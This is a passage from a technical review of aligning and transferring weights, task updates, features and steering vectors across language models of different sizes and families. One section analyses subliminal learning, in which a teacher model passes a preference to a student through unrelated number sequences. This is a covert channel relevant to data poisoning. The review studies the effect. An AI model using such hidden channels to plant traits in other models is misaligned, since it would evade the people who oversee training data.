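Many updates would satisfy this on a limited number of tokens, and solving for one directly can inflate it enormously. To avoid this, Rinaldi and colleagues fit two rectangular Procrustes maps from A's activations to B's, $T_{\text{in}}$ for the inputs and $T_{\text{out}}$ for the outputs. If B's activations were exactly A's activations after these maps, the solution would be

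$$\tau_B=T_{\text{out}}^\top\,\tau_A\,T_{\text{in}}$$

The method needs only forward passes through both models and a singular value decomposition for each map. When B is wider than A, the transported update has the same overall size as the original. One then multiplies the update by a factor $\alpha$, chosen on validation data, and adds it to B's weights.

Moving an update requires much less than matching whole weights. Model B keeps all its own weights, so features of B with no counterpart in A do no harm. The maps need to be accurate only in the directions the update uses, and a partly correct update can still help. An update that doesn't help leaves B almost unchanged if $\alpha$ is small. Theseus also fits separate maps for every matrix, whereas a function-preserving alignment needs one consistent map for the entire residual stream. It can even rotate a layer's neurons into one another,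 which would change the function if applied to the whole model.

For their main language test, Rinaldi and colleagues fine-tuned Google's T5-3B on five tasks, most of which involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. They transported each update to the encoder of T5-Large, froze the encoder, and trained a new linear classifier on its output. They used the same batches of 32 examples to fit the maps and to train the classifier. The table gives average accuracy.

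| Batches | T5-Large, original | T5-Large with the update | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57.87 | 79.91 | 22.04 |
| 50 | 76.78 | 84.08 | 7.30 |
| 100 | 81.91 | 85.84 | 3.93 |

Full fine-tuning of T5-Large gives 87.92. The update clearly helps when examples are scarce, and its advantage shrinks as the classifier gets more data. However, these two models are an easy pair because they have the same depth (24 encoder layers) and the same residual stream width (1,024 numbers). The larger one differs in having more neurons and larger attention blocks.

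They also tried reusing the classifier from the fine-tuned T5-3B instead of training a new one. Average accuracy was between 53.01 and 58.83. T5-Large with a random classifier averaged 42.37, which is roughly chance. A fairer baseline would give the original T5-Large the same trained classifier. On the RTE task, accuracy stayed at about 50% throughout, which is chance for a question with two possible answers.

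In a summarization test, an update from Flan-T5 raised T5-v1.1's score on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference summaries, from 0.105 to 0.144. Full fine-tuning reached 0.282. Flan-T5 descends from T5-v1.1, so shared ancestry could explain some of the gain.

The best controls are in the vision experiments, where the source and target did differ in width. The target model averaged 58.76 accuracy on eight image tasks. Padding the update with zeros to make it fit gave 58.50, and a random update gave 59.00. Sending a random update through the fitted maps gave between 58.92 and 59.13. Theseus reached 64.59 with one batch of images and 69.48 with 50. The gain with 50 batches was about a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. The maps alone achieve almost nothing, so the benefit must come from the content of the update. The T5 tests have no such controls, so we can't tell how much of their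 gain depends on the particular task vector.

Rinaldi and colleagues also moved updates from a vision transformer with 12 layers to a wider one with 24. They doubled the depth of the source by inserting a new layer after each original one, with weights halfway between those of its neighbours. The source's accuracy fell to 8.50%, as one would expect when averaging layers whose neurons are in unrelated orders. Yet the update computed from this deepened model raised the target's accuracy from 73.63% to 80.24%. Either the original layers carried enough of the update to be useful, or it matters little which layer receives which part. Repeating the experiment with the layers paired in reverse order would show which is true.

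## Aligning models from different families

Aligning models from different families involves all the difficulties of aligning models of different sizes. The models usually also differ in tokenizer, training data, attention head layout, position encoding and post-training. Meta's Llama 3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B are a useful example because one of the few attempts to merge weights across families used models of these two designs.

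| | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the embedding matrix | 128,256 | 152,064 |
| Width of the residual stream | 2,048 | 3,584 |
| Layers | 16 | 28 |
| Query heads per layer | 32 | 28 |
| Key and value heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Size of each head | 64 | 128 |
| Base of the rotary encoding | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

### What a change of family adds

Different tokenizers rule out an exact map between the whole networks, because the two models don't take the same inputs. One model may split a rare word into two tokens and the other into three, and each assigns probabilities to the tokens in its own vocabulary.

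The blocks in between can still correspond. Meta and Alibaba both built their vocabularies on one that OpenAI had released, so the two embedding matrices have rows for many of the same strings. Those rows can provide the starting rotation for weight matching. Activations are harder to pair, because the same text takes up a different number of positions in each model. Researchers can either compare only the positions where both tokenizers end a token at the same character, or reduce each text to a single vector per model. *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion* uses optimal transport to build a soft map between whole vocabularies, but it combines the models' predictions rather than their weights.

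No transformation can remove a difference in training data. If one model was trained on much more Chinese text than the other, some of its neurons may respond only to Chinese and have no counterpart in the other model. The match between the two models would then be partial at best.

One can convert the attention layouts of Llama and Qwen2.5 to a common form without changing either model's outputs. Copying each key and value head once for every query head that uses it turns both models into ordinary multi-head designs. Padding a head of 64 numbers with zeros makes it fit into one of 128, but attention scales its scores by head size, so that scaling must be corrected. Qwen2.5 also adds learned biases to its queries, keys and values, which one can set to zero for Llama.

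Position encoding limits alignment more strictly. In a head with $d$ coordinates, coordinate pair $c$ rotates at $\omega_c=b^{-2c/d}$ radians per token, where $b$ is the base, and the attention score is a sum of waves with these speeds over the distance between tokens. Llama has 32 speeds and Qwen has 64, but they share only the fastest, one radian per token. A Llama head and a Qwen head can therefore give the same scores at every distance only if both use only the pair with that speed.

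Approximate agreement is still possible. Llama's second speed is 0.664 and the nearest speed in Qwen is 0.649, so the two waves take about 110 tokens to drift a quarter turn apart. Heads that attend to the previous few words could therefore match well, and so could heads that rely on the slowest pairs, which barely turn over thousands of tokens.

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, is the easiest difference to deal with. It changes the weights relatively little, and Meta and Alibaba both publish their base models, so one can compare those instead.

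### How Transport and Merge works

In *Transport and Merge*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to move weights between dissimilar language models. They try to improve a small target model, for a language or field with little training text, using weights from a larger source model.

They run 2,000 texts from that language or field through both models. Each text gives one row of activations per layer, so token positions don't have to be matched. A channel is one coordinate of the vector that enters or leaves a weight matrix. The cost of matching channel $i$ of the target to channel $j$ of the source is $C_{ij}=1-\rho_{ij}$, where $\rho_{ij}$ is their correlation across the texts. The soft matching $Q$ is an optimal-transport plan like the one for layers of different width. With $n$ target and $n'$ source channels, each row of $Q$ sums to $1/n$ and each column to $1/n'$.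 The only difference is that the total cost includes a term $-\varepsilon H(Q)$, where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of $Q$, which favors plans that spread each channel over many others. Each pair of layers gets one plan for the inputs, $Q_{\text{in}}$, and one for the outputs, $Q_{\text{out}}$.

The total cost of a plan measures how different two layers are. Cui and colleagues use these costs in a second transport problem, which gives a weight $P_{\ell m}$ for every target layer $\ell$ and source layer $m$, so one target layer can draw on several source layers.

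In each module they select the 128 target neurons with the highest average activation on the same texts, and change only those. The new weights of these neurons are the corresponding entries of

$$(1-\alpha)\,W_A+\alpha\sum_mP_{\ell m}\,Q_{\text{out}}W_BQ_{\text{in}}^\top$$

Here $W_A$ is the target's matrix in layer $\ell$, while $W_B$ and the two plans change with the source layer $m$. On a Malay benchmark, the mixing strength $\alpha$ worked best between about 0.05 and 0.15, and larger values lowered scores in several categories. An optional last stage trains the target's own weights further while the added part stays fixed.

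At their usual setting, $\varepsilon=0.1$, the matching is very soft. Apart from factors that keep the row and column sums right, a pair's share of the plan is proportional to $e^{\rho/0.1}$. Suppose a target channel has a correlation of 0.5 with one source channel and 0 with 4,095 others. The correlated channel gets 148 times the weight of any other, but only 3.5% of the total. At a correlation of 0.9, it would get about two thirds.

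### What the merged models gained

The targets are Llama models, most with a billion parameters. The table gives scores out of 100 before fusion, after fusion, and after the optional training.

| Test | Source | Before | After fusion | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalayMMLU, humanities | Llama 3 8B | 42.30 | 46.19 | 48.81 |
| MalayMMLU, language | Llama 3 8B | 38.37 | 40.52 | 41.68 |
| Indonesian, four tests | Llama 3 8B | 38.43 | 39.18 | 39.30 |
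| Thai, three tests | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 45 | 50 |
| CMMLU, Cantonese | Chinese Llama 3 8B | 25.26 | 27.41 | 27.44 |
| Medicine, three tests | Llama 8B | 46.30 | 46.23 | 47.87 |
| Finance, three tests | Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 34 | 35 |

The Malay result is the most impressive because fusion alone raised scores in all five categories of the benchmark, by 2.1 to 3.9 points. The Thai gain comes entirely from grade-school mathematics, where the score rose from 50 to 64, while the general knowledge score fell from 15 to 13.

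The Cantonese gain is hard to interpret because the target model started at chance, which is about 25% on four-option questions. A guessing model can gain a point or two just by favouring a different letter if the correct answers aren't spread evenly across the four.

### Did the matching cause the gains?

Most of these merges don't cross families. Meta made Llama 3.2-1B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, so shared ancestry may explain why an 8B Llama source has channels that match those of a 1B Llama target.

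The source's size also made little difference. When Cui and colleagues replaced the 8B source with a general 1B Llama model, the Malay target still reached 47.65 in humanities after training, compared with 48.81 with the 8B source. More than four fifths of the improvement over the original 42.30 therefore didn't depend on the larger source. In the language category, the 1B source did slightly better (41.76 against 41.68). If this source was Llama 3.2-1B, the Malay target had been fine-tuned from it, and the source had little knowledge of Malay that the target lacked. A third source, described as a 32B Llama, gave 49.17, but Meta's Llama 3 series has no model of that size, so it is unclear what the source was.

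Qwen2.5-7B is the cleaner case because another developer made it. The three finance subjects have 100, 238 and 282 questions in the standard MMLU test set, or 620 in total. Going by the rounded scores, the number of correct answers rose from about 190 to about 206 after fusion, and to about 208 after training. The sampling error of a single score is about 12 questions, so the gain could easily be noise.

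Cui and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-7B as the source for the Malay and Indonesian targets. Both targets improved, but the comparison was between the target after the extra training and the untrained target, so it doesn't show how much fusion added beyond the same training without it. They also report that their method beats ordinary fine-tuning and distillation, but they show this in scores standardized within each domain, where a lead of a tenth of a point can look as large as a lead of ten points.

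The method may also be unable to find a correspondence between families even if one exists, because it matches individual coordinates, and the residual streams of separately trained models seem to differ by something like a rotation. A plan with only positive entries can't represent a general rotation, or even a flipped sign. A pruned model can inherit coordinates from its parent, so matching coordinates would suit the Llama pairs much better than a Llama and a Qwen.

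The theorem in the paper doesn't help to settle the matter. It states that applying the transported matrix to a target activation $h$ is the same as translating $h$ into the source's coordinates, applying the source's matrix and translating back:

$$\big(Q_{\text{out}}W_BQ_{\text{in}}^\top\big)h=Q_{\text{out}}\big(W_B(Q_{\text{in}}^\top h)\big)$$

This is the associative law of matrix multiplication, so it holds for any $Q$, including a random one. A corollary about uniqueness requires both translations to be invertible, which is impossible between layers of different width.

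The transported weights are also too small. Each row of $Q$ sums to $1/n$, and the formula multiplies $W_B$ by a plan on both sides. For a target matrix with 2,048 inputs and outputs, a transported weight is therefore at most about a four-millionth of the largest source weight. As written, the fusion formula shrinks the selected weights by 5% to 15% and adds almost nothing from the source.

The implementation probably uses a different scale from the printed formulas, because the appendix describes a safeguard for layer costs above 1,000 and the formulas can't give a cost above 2. The appendix also mentions keeping only the largest entries of each plan, which would sharpen the matching. Rescaling alone wouldn't be enough, because even if every row summed to 1, a source weight whose input and output channels both had the 3.5% match from the example above would enter at about 0.1% of its strength.

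Two simple controls would separate these explanations. The first would shrink the selected weights by the same percentage and add nothing. The second would scramble the matching by shuffling the rows and columns of each plan, with everything else unchanged. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports the second control. Without it, the results show that small changes to highly active neurons can raise some benchmark scores, but not that the changes have to come from corresponding neurons.

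### Other merges of unlike models

*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes that most merging methods assume the models share a backbone, or at least have compatible tensor shapes. Several recent methods try to avoid this assumption.

*Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) pads the smaller of two Qwen models to the size of the larger, or truncates the larger, and then takes a weighted average of their weights without aligning them first. It reports that this works more often than one would expect for pairs with billions of parameters. Although both models in each pair come from the same family, the result weakens any argument that a successful merge shows the alignment was right, because merging can succeed without alignment.

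This result seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' experiments, in which adding unaligned weights from Llama-2-13B badly damaged Llama-2-7B. The difference may come from how much was added, since a weighted average can stay close to one of the two models. Comparisons of merging methods should therefore hold the size of the change fixed.

*Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging* (2025) reports that, on vision and language tasks, merging networks with different structures can work about as well as merging networks with the same structure. *AdaMMS* merges models that handle both images and text. It maps one model's architecture onto the other's, merges the weights, and then searches for good mixing coefficients without labelled data.

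*LS-Merge* trains an autoencoder to compress a model's weights into a short code, then merges the codes of two models instead of their weights and decodes the result. A successful merge would be useful, but hard to interpret as evidence of correspondence between the models, because the decoder has learned what working weights look like and may turn a poor mixture of codes into working weights.

*Capability Is Not in the Weights*, an unreviewed forum post, reports that all 17 attempts to project a larger model's feed-forward weights into a 458-million-parameter model made the smaller model worse.

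### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning gives a different kind of evidence about whether weight updates carry over between models. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This worked when the teacher and student shared a base model, and Cloud and colleagues concluded that a shared base model was necessary.

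Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize the theory behind this restriction, which a short calculation illustrates. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0+\Delta$ the teacher's weights, with $\Delta$ small. Let $J$ be the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights on some set of inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

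$$\delta=\eta J^\top J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\Delta^\top\delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge0$$

A student with the same base as the teacher generally moves towards the teacher, and never away from it, whatever the inputs are. When the inputs are numbers, part of this movement can be in the directions that produce the love of owls. A student with a different base has a different derivative $J'$, and the part of its step caused by the trait is $\eta J'^\top J\Delta$. This part need not increase its love of owls.

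The same calculation applies if the second base model is just the first one with its neurons reordered and its residual stream rotated. Its weights are then $R\theta_0$ for some orthogonal matrix $R$, its derivative is $JR^\top$, and its step is $R\delta$. This is the same step in the new coordinates, so the student should acquire the trait just as strongly. If separately trained models differed only in their coordinates, subliminal learning between them would therefore be as strong as within one model. The argument is exact for plain gradient descent, but with Adam it holds only for reorderings, not for rotations.

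Tang and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on several types of pairs, mostly 160-million-parameter Pythia models and 1-billion-parameter OLMo models. Each student trained on numbers from a teacher tuned to favour an animal, and a matched control trained on numbers from an untuned model. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students.

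| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
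| OLMo: different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is statistically detectable in every row, so it does not strictly require a shared base, but it is usually far weaker without one. For two Pythia models that differ in both initial weights and data order, the median gain is about a fortieth of the gain within one model. The largest gain for such a pair was 61.1 points, although the strongest transfers between Pythia models often needed long training that also damaged the student's language modelling.

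Sharing only the random initial weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. That fits the calculation, in which $\theta_0$ is the weights at the start of fine-tuning. Two models that start pretraining from the same random weights but are trained on different text have different $\theta_0$.

While preparing these pairs, Tang and colleagues discovered that the PolyPythia variants released as differing only in their initial weights had not used different initialization seeds, so they retrained two such models themselves. The full reruns, which also change the data order, are therefore a better source of independent pairs than the released variants. The ancestry tests of Zhu and colleagues can check the reruns' independence with little compute.

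*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test across large families. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted to love cats, wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. A Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct student did so in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one seed, but smaller runs with two seeds per student showed the same gap.

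The weak transfer between models need not come from matching weights. Tang and colleagues built artificial sequences by drawing each number independently, at the frequency with which the teacher used it. When teacher and student shared a model, these sequences produced 40% to 92% of the usual transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. If two models have learned similar associations between numbers and words from human text, number frequencies could carry a preference from one to the other even if none of their neurons correspond.

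Transfer was also common between different models when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities on text the student had written. It occurred in 26 of 30 pairs, with no consistent advantage for a shared base. But much of this may be ordinary imitation, because the teacher's probabilities include the probability of the animal's name. In a version of the method that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the training signal left almost no transfer from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M.

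In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific explanation, that the teacher's preference acts like a fixed vector added to its activations and the student learns to reproduce that vector. They extracted such vectors for ten traits in each of two models. A model's own vector was more reliable than the other model's vector at making its trait-influenced text easier to predict, so at least part of the vector is specific to the model.

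The update that transfers a preference also seems to be simple, since Feng and colleagues found that one or two directions account for most of the transfer. With about 26,000 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 update named the cat in 87% of answers, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning. Moving such an update to another family may therefore only require a map that is accurate in a few directions, which would fit the partial success of task-vector transport.

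## What matching activations show about matching weights

Much of the hope for weight alignment comes from evidence about activations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) summarizes it as the claim that large models increasingly converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, across architectures and kinds of data such as text and images. If so, a map between activations should exist for most pairs of capable models. Activations do match fairly well, but this implies matching weights only under conditions that real models may not meet.

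### Stitching a small model to a larger one

One way to test a stitching map is to let one model start a computation and another finish it. The first model processes the text up to some middle layer, the map translates its residual-stream vector, and the second model's remaining layers predict the next token. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used affine maps of this kind to compare models of different sizes. They fitted one map in each direction between the small model's activations $h_A$ and the large model's activations $h_B$:

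$$h_A\mapsto h_AP_\uparrow+b_\uparrow,\qquad h_B\mapsto h_BP_\downarrow+b_\downarrow$$

Training minimized the squared error in predicting the other model's activations on web text, plus a penalty when mapping a vector up and then back down did not return the original. It did not use the next-token loss, so the combined model's next-token loss is a fair test of the maps.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Starts small, finishes large | Starts large, finishes small |
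|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The best combination starts in GPT-2 small and finishes in GPT-2 medium, and it works about as well as GPT-2 small alone. The other five combinations are clearly worse than either of the models they combine, but they still predict text, which they couldn't do if the two models' middle layers were unrelated.

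Chen and colleagues then used the maps to move sparse autoencoders from the small model to the large one. A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few features at a time, out of a dictionary of thousands, and ideally each feature stands for something a person can recognize. It computes the features $f$ and the reconstruction $\hat h$ as

$$f=\sigma(hW_e+b_e),\qquad \hat h=fW_d+b_d$$

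To apply it to the large model, one maps the activation down, runs the autoencoder, and maps the result back up. Because both maps are affine, these steps collapse into a new autoencoder for the large model, with adjusted biases and the weights

$$W_e'=P_\downarrow W_e,\qquad W_d'=W_dP_\uparrow$$

Moving the autoencoder from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B without further training raised the share of variance it left unexplained from 21% to 42%. The share rose from 17% to 52% in Pythia and from 11% to 39% in GPT-2. The transferred weights were more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia 160M, training from them reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than training from scratch. This saving assumes that the small model's autoencoder already exists, since training it takes about two thirds as much compute as training the large model's.

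The same maps can transfer a steering vector, a direction added to the activations to change a model's behaviour, such as the language it replies in. A German vector from Gemma 2B made the 9B model reply in German 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the 9B model's own vector. A Czech vector never worked after transfer, although the 9B model's own worked 55% of the time. Vectors for languages common in web text generally transferred better. Chen and colleagues also found that features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings, which would fit a partial correspondence between small and large models.

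In each of these pairs, both models come from the same family, but *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) covers all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its method learns how much each layer of the source model contributes to reconstructing each layer of the target model. Layers broadly kept their order, but each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, and allowing only one source layer lowered every retrieval score. Using several layers may help because neighbouring layers add to the same residual stream and so hold much of the same information. The method also passes the translated vectors through a small nonlinear network, so a good fit doesn't show that the two models are linearly related.

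### Agreement near the output

The strongest matches across families are at the last layer. Gorbett and Jana fitted an affine map from the final hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B to those of Llama 3 8B, then used Llama's unembedding matrix to turn the result into tokens. On 100 MMLU questions, Qwen scored 68 to 70 this way, compared with 70 using its own unembedding matrix. In the opposite direction, Llama scored 48 to 58, compared with 58 on its own. Quality dropped more on free-form answers. AI judges rated answers produced by mapping between Qwen and Llama models about 4 to 4.5 out of 10, while the models' own answers scored around 7. Over 23 model pairs, quality correlated at 0.898 with how often the two tokenizers split text the same way.

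There is a theoretical reason to expect a match at this layer. Gorbett and Jana cite a 2020 result by Roeder and colleagues that models with the same architecture, objective and data have linearly related representations. For final hidden states this follows from the outputs. Suppose two models with the same vocabulary assign the same probabilities to every next token. Their token scores can then differ only by a constant for each text. Subtracting one token's column from all the others in each unembedding matrix removes that constant. With $\bar U_A$ and $\bar U_B$ for the resulting matrices,

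$$h_A\bar U_A=h_B\bar U_B,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h_A=h_B\,\bar U_B\bar U_A^{+}$$

where $\bar U_A^{+}$ is a right inverse of $\bar U_A$, which normally exists because the vocabulary is much larger than the residual stream. Equal outputs are therefore enough to make the final hidden states linearly related, whatever happens in the layers below. A good match there is mainly evidence that the models behave alike, which is the weakest kind of correspondence.

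Gorbett and Jana conclude that linear compatibility appears only in the last one or two layers, because accuracy was 0% when they mapped states from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the model. But they seem to have sent these states to the unembedding matrix, skipping the target's remaining layers. A model's own middle-layer states might fail that test too. Chen and colleagues did run the remaining layers, and their middle-layer maps worked, although only within families.

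Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (*Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, 2026) compared five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, including Mamba, which has no attention. They averaged each model's final-layer vectors over the tokens of a short text, reduced the averages to 100 dimensions, and rotated each model's vectors towards the mean of all five. Given one model's vector for a text, they could then pick out the vector for the same text among 32 from another model 91% to 93% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. In the middle layers, rotations succeeded only 26% to 40% of the time, while unrestricted linear maps succeeded 56% to 67% of the time.

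This test may depend heavily on vocabulary. At the embedding layer, before any computation on the text, the rotations matched texts correctly about 99% of the time because the models had read the same words. Averaging over tokens could preserve some of that advantage at the last layer. One of the five models, OLMo-1B, got every question wrong on four sets of tasks, giving much the same irrelevant reply each time. Its vectors still matched those of the other models at least 77% of the time, so models can evidently share a geometry and behave very differently.

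### From activations to a single weight matrix

There is a case in which matching activations do determine weights. Take a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, $y=xW$. Run the same tokens through both models and store the inputs and outputs as the rows of $X_A$, $Y_A$, $X_B$ and $Y_B$. Suppose the models are related by known maps, $X_B=X_AS$ and $Y_B=Y_AT$. Then

$$X_BW_B=Y_B=Y_AT=X_AW_AT$$

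If $S$ is invertible, replacing $X_A$ with $X_BS^{-1}$ gives

$$X_B\big(W_B-S^{-1}W_AT\big)=0$$

So model B's matrix must act like $S^{-1}W_AT$ in every direction that the inputs span. If the inputs span the whole input space, the two matrices are equal. Otherwise the matrices can differ by any matrix $N$ with $X_BN=0$. The same result holds for a layer with a bias if the bias is treated as the weights on an extra input that is always 1.

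Real activations are related only approximately, so the coverage requirement is much stricter. If the inputs vary by only $\sigma$ in some direction, an error of size $\varepsilon$ in the outputs can cause an error of $\varepsilon/\sigma$ in the weights. Gabriel and colleagues found that in the middle layers of their four transformers, two directions accounted for at least 98% of the variance of the averaged vectors. A map could therefore explain 98% of the variance and provide almost no information about the weights in the remaining 1,500 or more directions.

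How well a map between two models works also depends on the text. Gorbett and Jana fitted a map from an OpenAI embedding model to a Google one on Wikipedia articles and film reviews, then used it for other tasks. Classifying news topics from the mapped vectors was 86% accurate, compared with 92% for the Google model's own vectors. Classifying questions by type was only 58% accurate, compared with 95%.

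Moving a sparse autoencoder from a small model to a large one is easier than finding the large model's own weights. The formula of Chen and colleagues keeps the small model's features and rewrites their weights in the large model's coordinates. The result is not the autoencoder that training on the large model would have produced. One could rewrite a feed-forward block from the small model in the same way, and it might even work inside the large model, but that would not show that the large model had learned the same block. The rewritten matrices also can't use all of the larger stream. Pythia 70M's stream has 512 numbers and Pythia 160M's has 768, so the transferred matrices have rank at most 512.

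### Two networks with the same function and different neurons

The derivation needs known maps on both sides of a single matrix. Stitching provides maps between residual streams, and there is at least one whole block, with its nonlinear operations, between one layer's stream and the next. The two-neuron network from the earlier swapping example, here called $f$, shows what can go wrong. For inputs between $-1$ and $1$, compare it with a one-neuron network $g$:

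$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-1$$

$g$ also outputs $x$, because $x+1$ is never negative and so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The inputs and outputs of the two networks agree perfectly, but $f$ has two neurons and $g$ has one, so their neurons cannot be matched one to one.

For $x=0.5$, the neurons of $f$ have the values 0.5 and 0, and the neuron of $g$ has the value 1.5. For $x=-0.5$, the values are 0 and 0.5 in $f$, and 0.5 in $g$. The neuron of $g$ equals the first neuron of $f$ minus the second, plus 1, but no affine map recovers the neurons of $f$ from that of $g$. Correlations would be misleading too. Over evenly spread inputs, the first neuron of $f$ has a correlation of 0.89 with the neuron of $g$, so a matching algorithm would pair them. It would leave out the second neuron, the only one in $f$ that is active when $x$ is negative.

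Two networks can have the same size and agree on every input without having matching parameters. In the example, $f$ and $g$ differ in size and agree only on a limited range (at $x=-2$, $f$ gives $-2$ and $g$ gives $-1$). But the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)-1$ equals $x$ for every input, like $f$. It has two neurons with the same incoming and outgoing weights as those of $f$, and only the biases differ. Its neurons switch on or off at $-1$ instead of 0, and no reordering or rescaling can change that.

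A better objection is that a straight line is an unusually simple function, with no bends to show where neurons switch. If a ReLU network with one hidden layer computes a function with a bend, some neuron must switch exactly there. For example, a network that computes $|x|$ needs a neuron that switches at 0. The more bends a block's function has within the range of its inputs, the less freedom there is in choosing its neurons. But two language models' blocks match only approximately, on limited text, and each block has thousands of neurons, so how much freedom remains in practice has to be measured.

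### Few neurons recur across seeds

The best direct measurement is by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They distinguish representational universality, where models hold similar information, from implementation universality, where individual components do the same job. To test the second, they took five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seed and ran 100 million tokens through each. For every neuron $i$ in one model, they found the highest correlation $\rho$ with any neuron in each of the others. They then subtracted the highest correlation $\bar\rho$ with a randomly rotated version of the other model's neurons:

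$$\varrho_i=\frac1{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j\rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of the other four models. If individual neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary directions in the same layer, the difference would be near zero. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if the difference exceeds 0.5.

In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was 1.3% in Pythia 160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The threshold is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, and a lower one would include more neurons. Comparing models that differ only in their random seed was meant to be the most favourable case, so the share may well be smaller between models of different sizes or families.

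The neurons that do recur, called universal neurons, usually have a clear role. Some respond to a particular letter, to a comma in the previous token, or to medical text. They also tend to have large weights and to be inactive most of the time. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked them through training in five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% remained universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly increased the loss, even though they are few.

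### Features vary more than the subspaces they span

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that sparse autoencoder features, a possible alternative to neurons as the units to match, aren't stable even within one language model. They trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

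The language model never changed, so the differences came from training the autoencoders. Any comparison of two language models by their features therefore needs a baseline from two autoencoders trained on the same model. If those two autoencoders share only 42% of their features, 40% between two different models would be close to the best possible result.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only the decoder weights, which is a looser test. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, while 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The unstable features mattered less, since removing four times as many of them did less damage than removing stable ones. Most of the stability disappeared when they repeated the procedure on a randomly initialized GPT-2, so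 the architecture and method alone don't explain it.

The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but the subspace they spanned did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. Their autoencoders tended to find the plane but divided it up differently each time. In GPT-2, however, the subspace is far less specific than a plane. Its effective dimension is about 60% of that of the full space, and even two unrelated subspaces of that size must overlap considerably.

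### Subspaces or functions?

This evidence may mean that weights correspond between subspaces but not between individual neurons. Training would determine which subspaces a layer reads from and writes to, but the axes within them would vary from run to run. This fits the unstable features and Theus and colleagues' finding that nearly all the benefit of learned matching came from rotating the residual stream. If this interpretation is correct, comparing neurons one by one underestimates how well two models correspond.

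This can't be the whole explanation for feed-forward blocks. Rotating a block's neurons generally changes what the block computes, so two blocks whose neurons span the same subspace along different axes would usually compute different functions.

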